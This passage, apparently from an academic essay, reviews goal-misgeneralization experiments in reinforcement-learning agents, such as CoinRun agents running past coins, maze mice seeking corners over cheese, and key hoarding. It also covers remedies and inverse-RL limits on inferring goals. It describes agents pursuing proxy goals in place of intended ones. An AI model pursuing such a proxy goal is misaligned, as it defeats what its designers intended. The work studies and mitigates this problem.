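The network of Koch and colleagues had no memory and chose each button press from a single frame, so once the coin had scrolled out of view, having passed it could not affect what the agent did. Its failure to turn back is therefore weak evidence about its goal. Two other observations are stronger evidence. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained had a memory, and they ran past the coin too. Armstrong and colleagues found their agent jumping up and down against the right wall while the coin was visible on the screen behind it. Another agent, which they had trained further on an estimated reward for coins, went back and got the coin from the same position, so the level did not prevent turning back.

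Still, the agent may never have registered the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure which button to press. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended there, so the agent had never learned what to do next.

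Trinh and colleagues then trained a second network, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. When this network received the screen as input, it called for help 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the output of a late layer of the agent's network, it called for help 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. It had learned to call for help near ledges, where coins often lay. They take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

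If this is right, the agent ignores coins because nothing in its late processing responds to them, and saying that it prefers the wall would be misleading. Its goal also could not be about coins if Neander's theory is extended to goals. The evidence is indirect, though. The second network found a good strategy that did not need the coin, so training may have done little to make it detect a faint trace of one.

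### The critic and the permeable wall

In the published version of their work, Koch and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, although the coin may still have had some influence.

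The experimenters varied the stage of the level and the presence of a coin, and the result counts against the coin as the agent's goal. The end of the level remains a candidate, but the experiment can't distinguish between the wall, the scenery around it and the agent's position, because all three changed together.

It is not obvious that a high estimate expresses a goal. Because a fixed bonus for the coin is the only reward, the critic estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted for the time it will take, as *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of another CoinRun agent, explains. If $T$ is the number of steps until the agent gets the coin, then

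$$V(s) \approx \text{bonus} \times \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{coin collected}\}\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.999.$$

A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 10 steps is worth 99% of the bonus, and one 200 steps away is worth 82%. The chance of dying on the way lowers the estimate further. An accurate critic would therefore have given its highest estimates near the end wall throughout training. When it does the same at an end wall with no coin, its prediction is false. Its output therefore has the direction of fit of a belief, and an agent with this false belief could still want coins.

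To see whether the actor's behavior matched the critic's estimates, Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the actor went through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. They considered three candidate goals, which were to move to the coin, move to the wall or move right, and concluded that the policy pursues the last.

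The test rules out a goal of *being* at the wall, but it is weaker evidence against a goal of *touching* the wall, because the agent touched it every time. Each training level ended as soon as the agent succeeded, so training did not shape what the agent would do afterwards. A level with the end wall on the agent's left would separate the two candidates more clearly.

The actor and the critic probably disagree because training gives them different tasks. In most training levels, the actor could do well by avoiding hazards and moving right, whatever the distance to the wall. The critic needed that distance because its estimate depends on the time remaining. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar specialization in Procgen agents. They trained actors and critics with separate networks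 and compared each network with one shared by both. Relative to the shared network, the actor's network carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken and 20% less about which training level it was in. The critic's carried 48% less about the action and 35% more about the level. This finding applies only loosely to the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic shared a network that split only near the output.

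"The agent's goal" is therefore ambiguous. To predict what the finished agent will do, a researcher needs to know only about the actor, because the critic does not affect the agent's choices. If the agent will be trained further, the critic also matters, because its estimates would shape what the actor learns next. Koch and colleagues add that an actor could pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned to value the right one. A researcher who inspected only the critic would then miss the problem.

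### Cheese or corner

The first maze test separated the cheese from the upper right corner. The mouse still went to the corner, which counts against the cheese as the object of its goal. The object could still be either the corner of the maze or the upper right part of the screen. An experimenter could separate these two by varying the size of the maze.

Koch and colleagues group this result with CoinRun as an "action space proxy", in which the agent replaces the reward with a simple pattern of movement such as "move right". That description fits the coin agent better than it fits the mouse. The mazes came from Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. To reach the upper right corner, a mouse must often go left or down first, and one that only moved up and right would soon get stuck. It is therefore more plausible that the mouse is pursuing a place than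 that the coin agent is.

### Yellow gem or red line

The second maze test set color against shape, rather than an object against a position or direction as in the previous two experiments. In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In the published version, they trained the agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

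The experimenters had chosen two descriptions of the agent's goal in advance, *the yellow thing* and *the line*. The result is evidence against *the line* and is consistent with *the yellow thing*. Neither goal would clearly be a mistake, because the training did not determine which feature the designers cared about.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this behavior. They found that the game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the network receives it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If these disappearances are independent, an agent with no preference that goes to the only visible object, and picks at random when both or neither are visible, would choose the gem 65% of the time. Poor visibility may have inflated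 the 89%, but it doesn't seem to fully explain it. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both stayed visible in small, simple mazes, most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They then replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents chose the line over the gem. Color could still explain this choice, even though it looks like a preference for shape. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green grid would respond to a yellow gem or a green line and largely miss a red line. It would choose the gem in the original test, but "the yellow thing" would be the wrong description of its target. A better description would be "whatever is bright in the green channel", which was not on the original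 list of candidates.

This explanation has some support. On black backgrounds, how strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Other factors must also affect that choice, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem. The green channel alone can't explain this, since the gem is bright in that channel.

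In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in three colors, and found that shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than color did.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The gem experiments support the more modest conclusion that experimenters choose the candidate descriptions, and may leave out the best one, but do not decide whether the agent's behavior fits each candidate.

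### Keys and chests

The fourth agent played a maze game in which it collected keys and spent one to open each chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so collecting every key no longer led to more reward.

The agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. Koch and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

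This rules out an agent that wants only to open chests and plans well for the levels it is in. It does not show that the agent wants keys for their own sake. An agent that wanted to open chests but always treated keys as scarce would also hoard them. So would one that had learned to collect all the keys and then open the chests. Testing the agent on levels with keys but no chests would help a little, because an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests, and could tell that the level had no chests, would have no reason to pick up the keys.

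In the same experiment, the top right corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys the agent had collected, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. This is a real case of the disjunction problem about what a goal refers to. Perhaps the agent's goal was about keys and it mistook the pictures for keys, or perhaps its goal was about anything that looks like a key and it made no mistake.

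### Why retained skill matters

These inferences all depend on the agent remaining competent in the changed environment. In slides presenting their work, Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a case in which a change in contrast corrupts what the agent sees. If an agent that can barely see the level misses the coin, we learn almost nothing about its goal, because an agent with any goal might have missed it. But if an agent gets past every obstacle and still passes a coin it could have reached, a lack of skill is a poor explanation for why it missed the coin.

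However, an agent can keep some parts of its competence and lose others. The coin agent could still run and jump, but if Trinh and colleagues are right, it could not pick out coins. This makes the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues harder to apply. The coin agent would meet that definition if a little tuning were enough to make it respond to coins, but not if it had to learn about them from scratch.

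It is also hard to measure an agent's skill without first assuming what it is trying to do. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by measuring how many steps an agent took to reach *either* object. Their trained agents took 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96. They could then plot each agent's preference against the skill it retained. Some agents did badly when the test included a blue line, so an even split between the objects might only have meant they were wandering. Other agents took short routes and still showed no preference, which is better evidence of indifference.

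They also measured how often a competent agent stepped on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% rate of reaching one object first as a full preference for it.

Sometimes an apparent loss of skill depends on the agent's goal. In one level used by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent stayed on the left and avoided the monsters. The agent they had given further training ran straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach it. The standard agent looks timid, but caution made more sense if it was trying to reach the far right, because it had to get past the monsters.

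### Mixed choices

Agents often choose one thing in some trials and another in the rest. An agent that does this may have several goals that it weighs against each other, or a single goal that depends on circumstances. Its choices may also be partly random.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell which of two goals an agent has learned. They trained an agent in a grid world where it was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. This training was consistent with a goal of always preferring shields to apples and with a goal of preferring them only while there were monsters. When the agent was then allowed to play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on. Afterwards it collected more shields and fewer apples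 than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not collect only shields.

Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal in the middle of a spectrum between the two candidate goals. Their averages over 100 episodes would also fit an agent that weighs shields against apples at every step, or one that switches between them for some reason unrelated to monsters. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to remove the monsters, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's individual choices change.

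Brown and Young tested for randomness more directly. They put each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The last count is useful because an agent that cares about neither object might otherwise look torn between them. They then gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent, such that

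$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The scores would have been little help in predicting these pairs if the agent's choices had no consistent order. Most of the mixed choices therefore reflect graded preferences, at least in the sense that a single ranking of objects accounts for them. This is surprising, since nothing in training rewarded the agents for being consistent about pairs of objects.

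We cannot infer from such a ranking what the agent's goal is about. Suppose an agent trained to reach red crosses goes to a red plus sign more often than to a blue ring. It may value red plus signs to some degree, or it may value only red crosses and partly mistake the plus sign for one. We could measure how strongly the plus sign attracts the agent by lengthening the route to it, but an agent that mistook the plus sign for a cross might be just as willing to take the longer route.

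## Effects of changing what the agent was trained on

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed an agent's surroundings after training. They can also keep the tests the same and change the training, to find out which parts of an agent's history affect what it pursues. This bears on reference because, according to teleological theories, an agent's history determines what its goals are about. If history also determined what agents do, a designer with good training records could work out both what an agent's goals are about and what it will do.

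### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin appeared somewhere other than the right-hand end. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often in the test, and moving it more often helped further. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end reached the coin more often than that, so it may have responded to coins slightly. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained showed almost no such response.

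Shah and colleagues varied where the coins could be during training. Spreading them over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agents to collect coins anywhere. Because the positions were a tenth of the level's length apart, these agents had met coins in only three places, two of them short of the end. Agents that sought only coins near the right-hand end would have earned as much reward in training, but these agents learned something broader. This may be because the screen scrolls with the player, so a coin looks much the same anywhere in the level.

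The maze required more variety in training than the coin levels did. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region at the upper right corner, and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but to their surprise it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This probably did it little harm, because if the cheese is always near the corner, the mouse can go there first and then look for it. By contrast, a coin agent that runs to the end of the level may miss the coin altogether.

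An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains evidence against that goal. Shah and colleagues' agent trained on 25-step episodes earned rewards for apples and never for shields, but it later collected too many shields. Monsters were almost always present during its training, so always preferring shields reduced its reward only slightly. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

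Designers also have to think of the right features to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Both a goal of booking restaurants and a goal of booking whatever Alice prefers would fit that training, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in it.

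### The same training with different random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents in groups of 100, varying only the random seed within each group. The seed is a number that sets a network's initial weights and determines which levels it trains on. Every agent in the first group learned to reach a yellow line, so only the seed can explain why they chose differently between a yellow gem and a red or green line. A second group, trained against a black background, split about evenly between a red line and a green one.

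The color channel each agent used to find the line probably explains much of this variation, but it can't explain all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose the line again in the test, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each. The researchers could not explain why.

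Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. At that rate, a team that trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one like it. A finding about one agent's goal may therefore not hold for another agent trained by the same procedure. Since the seed also changed the training levels, we can't tell how much of the variation came from the initial weights.

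### How earlier goals affect later ones

Brown and Young studied training history more systematically. They wanted to use an agent's *training pipeline*, the sequence of tasks it learned on, to predict what the agent would pursue in new situations.

The four shapes and three colors (black, red and blue) made 12 training goals. Brown and Young trained one agent to reach each object, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red and black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a second analysis, they added agents that had trained with a distractor, an object that brought no reward, for a total of 298 agents. Some of the 276 test pairs included a color or shape that had never been part of a training goal. Each agent's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well, so they could ask how training had produced the rankings.

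Shape usually outweighed color, but the balance depended on the object. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

In both cases, pursuing the color and pursuing the shape would have earned the same reward in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument in which Krakovna and Kramar assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. The maze results are evidence against that assumption, at least for agents of this kind.

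Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although it got no reward for either in the second stage.

When two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. The learning curves suggest that this happened because the agent had little left to learn. Agents often did worse for a while after their goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

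Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature, and agents often valued crosses much less if crosses came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

### Predicting preferences from training

To explain these effects, Brown and Young simulate how an agent's preferences develop, using a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten numbers, and has five steps:

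1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features (four colors and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others.
2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, $w$, and let the value it puts on an object be $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. The chance of reaching an object is proportional to $e^{v}$, and the chance of reaching nothing is proportional to 1.
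4. Simulate training by changing $w$ in small steps that increase $J = \pi + \tau h(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance of reaching the goal. The entropy $h(\pi)$ is greatest when $\pi$ is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. A second stage starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. One set of 57 such numbers serves all 298 agents.

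If there is no distractor, step 4 raises the goal's value until it reaches $1/\tau$. The result is approximately

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^{2}}\; S^{\top}\phi.$$

In other words, training makes up whatever value the goal still lacks and divides it among the goal's features.

Suppose, for example, that $1/\tau$ is 1, all features learn at the same rate and none affects another. An agent with no preferences trains on red diamonds. Training raises their value to 1, so red and diamond gain 0.5 each. The agent then trains on red crosses, which already have a value of 0.5 because they are red. Training adds only the remaining 0.5, so red and cross gain 0.25 each.

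| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This small model reproduces the main effects. Diamonds keep their value after the second stage, crosses gain only half as much as they would have without the first stage, and reversing the order of the stages changes the result. Less obviously, after training on red diamonds and then red crosses, the simulated agent values a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1, so it prefers its old goal to its latest one.

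Agents learn the real features at different rates. In the fitted model, the rates were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Training on red crosses therefore adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red, while training on red diamonds adds more to red than to diamonds. This matches the preferences of the two real agents.

Excluding near-ties, the full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of cases. Accuracy was 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.10% for a version that ignored the order of the stages, so the effects of order are real but explain little of the overall variation. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the full model's accuracy was 79.03%.

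These figures come from the agents used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low on agents not used in the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of random guessing. This is good evidence that the model captures something about how preferences form.

In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so the model can't represent an agent that wants red crosses but not other crosses or other red things. Allowing for combinations of features raised the accuracy of a simpler version from 84.16% to 85.61%, so they may matter a little. Brown and Young also used one network design, one training algorithm and one seed per agent. They argue that many similar pipelines partly make up for the single seeds, but rare outcomes like those among the 512 white-line agents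 would be easy to miss with one seed per agent.

### Two remedies

If agents learn the wrong goal because the levels that would correct them are too rare, training could seek out those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes finding them by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level $\theta$ and the score that the agent's policy $\pi$ gets:

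$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most $\alpha$ below the best possible average score. Real training stops when the agent is nearly optimal, say within $\varepsilon$ of that best average. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training may stop with a mouse that ignores the cheese.

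Minimax-regret training minimizes the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose levels where doing so loses the most reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mix of the available levels. The method assumes that designers can train the agent on the levels that matter and that the reward is correct on those levels.

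In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them repeatedly. In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice unless the cheese was outside the corner in about 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods prevented this at 1%, and some did so at lower percentages. The most successful method could edit levels and had access to the best possible score on each. It worked in all three games tested, even when only 0.001% of the levels in the original mix distinguished the two goals.

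Usually nobody knows the best possible score. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, where agents rarely got a high score by chance. Some of the mice also missed the cheese in particular places, though they found it in most parts of a maze.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, *concept extrapolation*, in which an agent uses unrewarded experience of new levels to work out what its old rewards might have been for. After the usual CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin moved. A proprietary algorithm compared this experience with the rewarded and unrewarded experience from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by picking one of two images,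 each typical of one candidate. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps using the chosen reward.

This agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for the program that ignores coins. A "prudent" version, which pursued both candidates without using the human answer, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. The comparison is not quite even, because the standard agent had no extra training on levels with the coin moved.

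Both candidates were consistent with every reward the agent had received, so it could not have worked out from its history which one to pursue. The person's answer provided that information.

### Whether history settles reference

Training history predicts much of what these agents are disposed to do, but this does not show that it determines what their goals refer to. A person's birthplace may predict their accent, for example, without the accent being about the birthplace.

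Whether the agents that differed only in their seeds share a goal may depend on the theory of reference. All of them earned their rewards by reaching a yellow line, so on Papineau's teleological theory they share a goal, and the ones that choose a yellow gem over a green line have made a mistake or settled for a substitute. On success semantics, which ties an agent's goals to what its present dispositions tend to bring about, the gem-choosers and the line-choosers may well have different goals. More training runs would not decide between the theories, because both are consistent with the same facts about what the agents do.

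The theories also disagree about the effect of moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. Only coins brought reward, with or without those levels. On Papineau's theory, the agents would therefore have had the same goal anyway, and the extra variety made them better at pursuing it. On success semantics, the variety probably gave them a new goal. If Neander's theory is extended to goals, the answer depends on whether the variety made the network respond to coins for the first time.

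Training in stages creates a problem for the historical theories. The agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses kept a preference for blue things even though it was no longer rewarded for reaching them. A teleological theorist must decide whether the old rewards still determine what that preference is about or whether only recent ones do.

On Buckner's theory, a state is about whatever further learning would make it track better. This theory faces a related difficulty, because what an agent would learn next depends on what it has already learned. Training on red crosses taught a new agent mainly to pursue crosses, but it taught an agent that already pursued red diamonds mainly to pursue red things. Applying the theory therefore requires taking the agent's earlier learning into account.

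## Limits on inferring a goal from behavior

Training records narrow down the goals an agent might be pursuing but rarely identify a single one, so researchers also have to infer the goal from the agent's behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* formalizes this task. It starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is *identifiability*, which is whether even unlimited data of a given kind could single out one goal among the candidates.

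### Two kinds of ambiguity

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, worked out which rewards could explain a given policy. Suppose that an agent acts optimally and that $R$ lists its reward for arriving at each location, or *state*. The policy $\pi$ is optimal if departing from it for one step, in any state, would never lead to more reward in the long run:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

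The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, under the policy and under the action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. Many lists $R$ satisfy these inequalities for the same policy.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for this. One is *representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does anywhere. A mouse that gets 1 for cheese and 0 elsewhere behaves just like one that gets 12 for cheese and 2 elsewhere, and Amin and Singh reasonably treat the difference as a choice of units. A constant reward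 is a harder problem because it makes all outcomes equally good, so any behavior is optimal and none can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to get the right answer only for agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in any observed so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes a shortest route to a square $x$ in a maze. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square $y$ on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11, it values $y$ too, and its choice helps the experimenter estimate how much.

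Throughout training, the mouse's behavior did not show whether its goal was to reach the cheese or the corner. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent encounters situations that distinguish between possible goals only after training.

### What choosing the environments can achieve

An experimenter with enough control over the environments can remove experimental ambiguity altogether. Amin and Singh prove this for an "omnipotent" experimenter, who can make any action lead from any state to any other with any probability. Their procedure has two stages:

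1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series of rounds finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches from one option to the other shows where the state lies between worst and best.

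Each round tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error. For a maze of 100 squares and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 experiments would be enough.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every new environment, so it has to know how each one works. Its reward must stay the same across environments and depend only on the state it reaches. If the reward could also depend on the move that led there, shaping bonuses would be another difference that no experiment could detect. The experimenter must also see what the agent would do in every state, not just along one path.

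Experimenters can add walls to a mouse's maze, but they can't offer the mouse a gamble between opposite ends of it. When experiments are limited in this way, Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the maze that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions. They prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 maze was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even in their best result from a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points.

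### A mouse at a fork

Real agents make mistakes, so a single choice rarely rules out a goal. It can still make one goal more probable than another. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{corner} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{move})} = \frac{P(\text{corner})}{P(\text{cheese})} \times \frac{P(\text{move} \mid \text{corner})}{P(\text{move} \mid \text{cheese})}.$$

Suppose the two goals are equally probable at the start. In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so each move has the same probability under both goals. The ratio of those probabilities is always 1, so the odds are still even after a million moves.

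If the cheese is moved so that the routes to the cheese and the corner share a corridor and then divide at a fork, the mouse's path along the corridor still provides no evidence about its goal. Suppose that at the fork the mouse takes the branch leading to its goal 90% of the time. It is then nine times as likely to take the corner branch if its goal is the corner than if its goal is the cheese (0.9/0.1), so taking that branch moves the odds in favor of the corner from 1:1 to 9:1. Two more corner choices in other mazes would raise the odds to 729:1, and one cheese choice would then lower them to 81:1.

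*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls places like the fork "critical decision points". Its robot finds them by calculating how much a person's predicted next action varies across the candidate goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures how much information a path carries about a goal. If both goals are equally likely at first, the fork carries about 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the goal. The amount depends on the observer's prior, so someone already nearly certain would learn much less.

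The factor of 9 also depends on how the mouse makes mistakes. If it can slip at any step, its second step along the corner branch adds another factor of 9, because a mouse that wanted cheese would probably have turned back. If it picks a branch and sticks to it, the later steps add no evidence. And if it overlooks the cheese because of a blind spot, it will mostly repeat the same mistake over a hundred runs through the same maze.

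We can add a third candidate, "cheese if near, otherwise corner", and give all three the same initial probability. The table shows what happens if the mouse chooses the corner when the cheese is far from the fork and then faces a fork with the cheese nearby.

| Candidate goal | At the start | After choosing the corner, cheese far | Then choosing the cheese, cheese near | Or then choosing the corner, cheese near |
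|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 33% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Corner | 33% | 47% | 9% | 89% |
| Cheese if near, otherwise corner | 33% | 47% | 82% | 10% |

More tests with distant cheese would never distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the conditional goal. Tests with nearby cheese do, but the experimenter has to try several distances to find out where "near" ends. Cheese just behind a wall would show whether the mouse goes by the length of the route or by how close the cheese looks. A mouse that values the cheese and the corner equally, and goes to whichever is closer, would also go to nearby cheese. To detect this, the experimenter has to change the size of the maze so that the corner moves while the cheese stays at a fixed distance from the mouse.

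Applying Bayes' rule does not show whether a candidate goal is missing. A goal that nobody thought to include has a probability of zero, and nothing the mouse does can raise it. In the first tests with the yellow gem, nobody had thought to include "whatever is bright in the green channel" as a candidate.

### The belief confound

The calculation assumed that a mouse that wants cheese knows where the cheese is. If the mouse instead believes the cheese is always in the upper right corner, it will act exactly like a mouse that wants to reach the corner, so moving the cheese won't reveal which goal it has.

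A little algebra shows how belief and desire trade off. Let $c$ be the value the mouse places on cheese and $k$ the value it places on being in the corner. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the cheese being in the corner, as opposed to one other place. Going to the corner has an expected value of $pc + k$, and going to the other place has an expected value of $(1-p)c$, so the mouse chooses the corner if

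$$k > (1 - 2p)\,c.$$

If $p$ is 0, the mouse goes to the corner only if it values the corner more than the cheese, but if $p$ is 1, it goes there even if the corner is worth nothing to it. An observer who sees the mouse go to the corner can infer only that the inequality holds.

Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a capable agent's policy and goals together determine an approximate world model. Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its behavior which one the agent is more likely to achieve. This only works for agents that accept goals as input. The mouse receives only pixels, so nobody can give it a known goal and infer its beliefs from how it pursues that goal.

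An AI system's goals and beliefs are often both unknown, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that this leaves attributions of either "very underdetermined". Economists have the same problem with human choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that behavior cannot identify both rewards and beliefs without further assumptions. One remedy is to assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities and that the reward for one action in each state is known. If the assumption about rewards is wrong, the model can fit people's behavior perfectly and still mispredict it in a new environment.

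Machine learning does not remove the problem. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers the beliefs and desires of simulated agents from their paths. The model could learn to do this because the simulator supplied the right answers during training, and the paper does not claim that behavior alone would have identified those beliefs and desires.

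An agent may also be bad at getting what it wants. A mouse that hates the corner but always chooses the worst action for its own goal would run to the corner too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simplicity is not enough to rule out such explanations, even though this one seems needlessly complicated.

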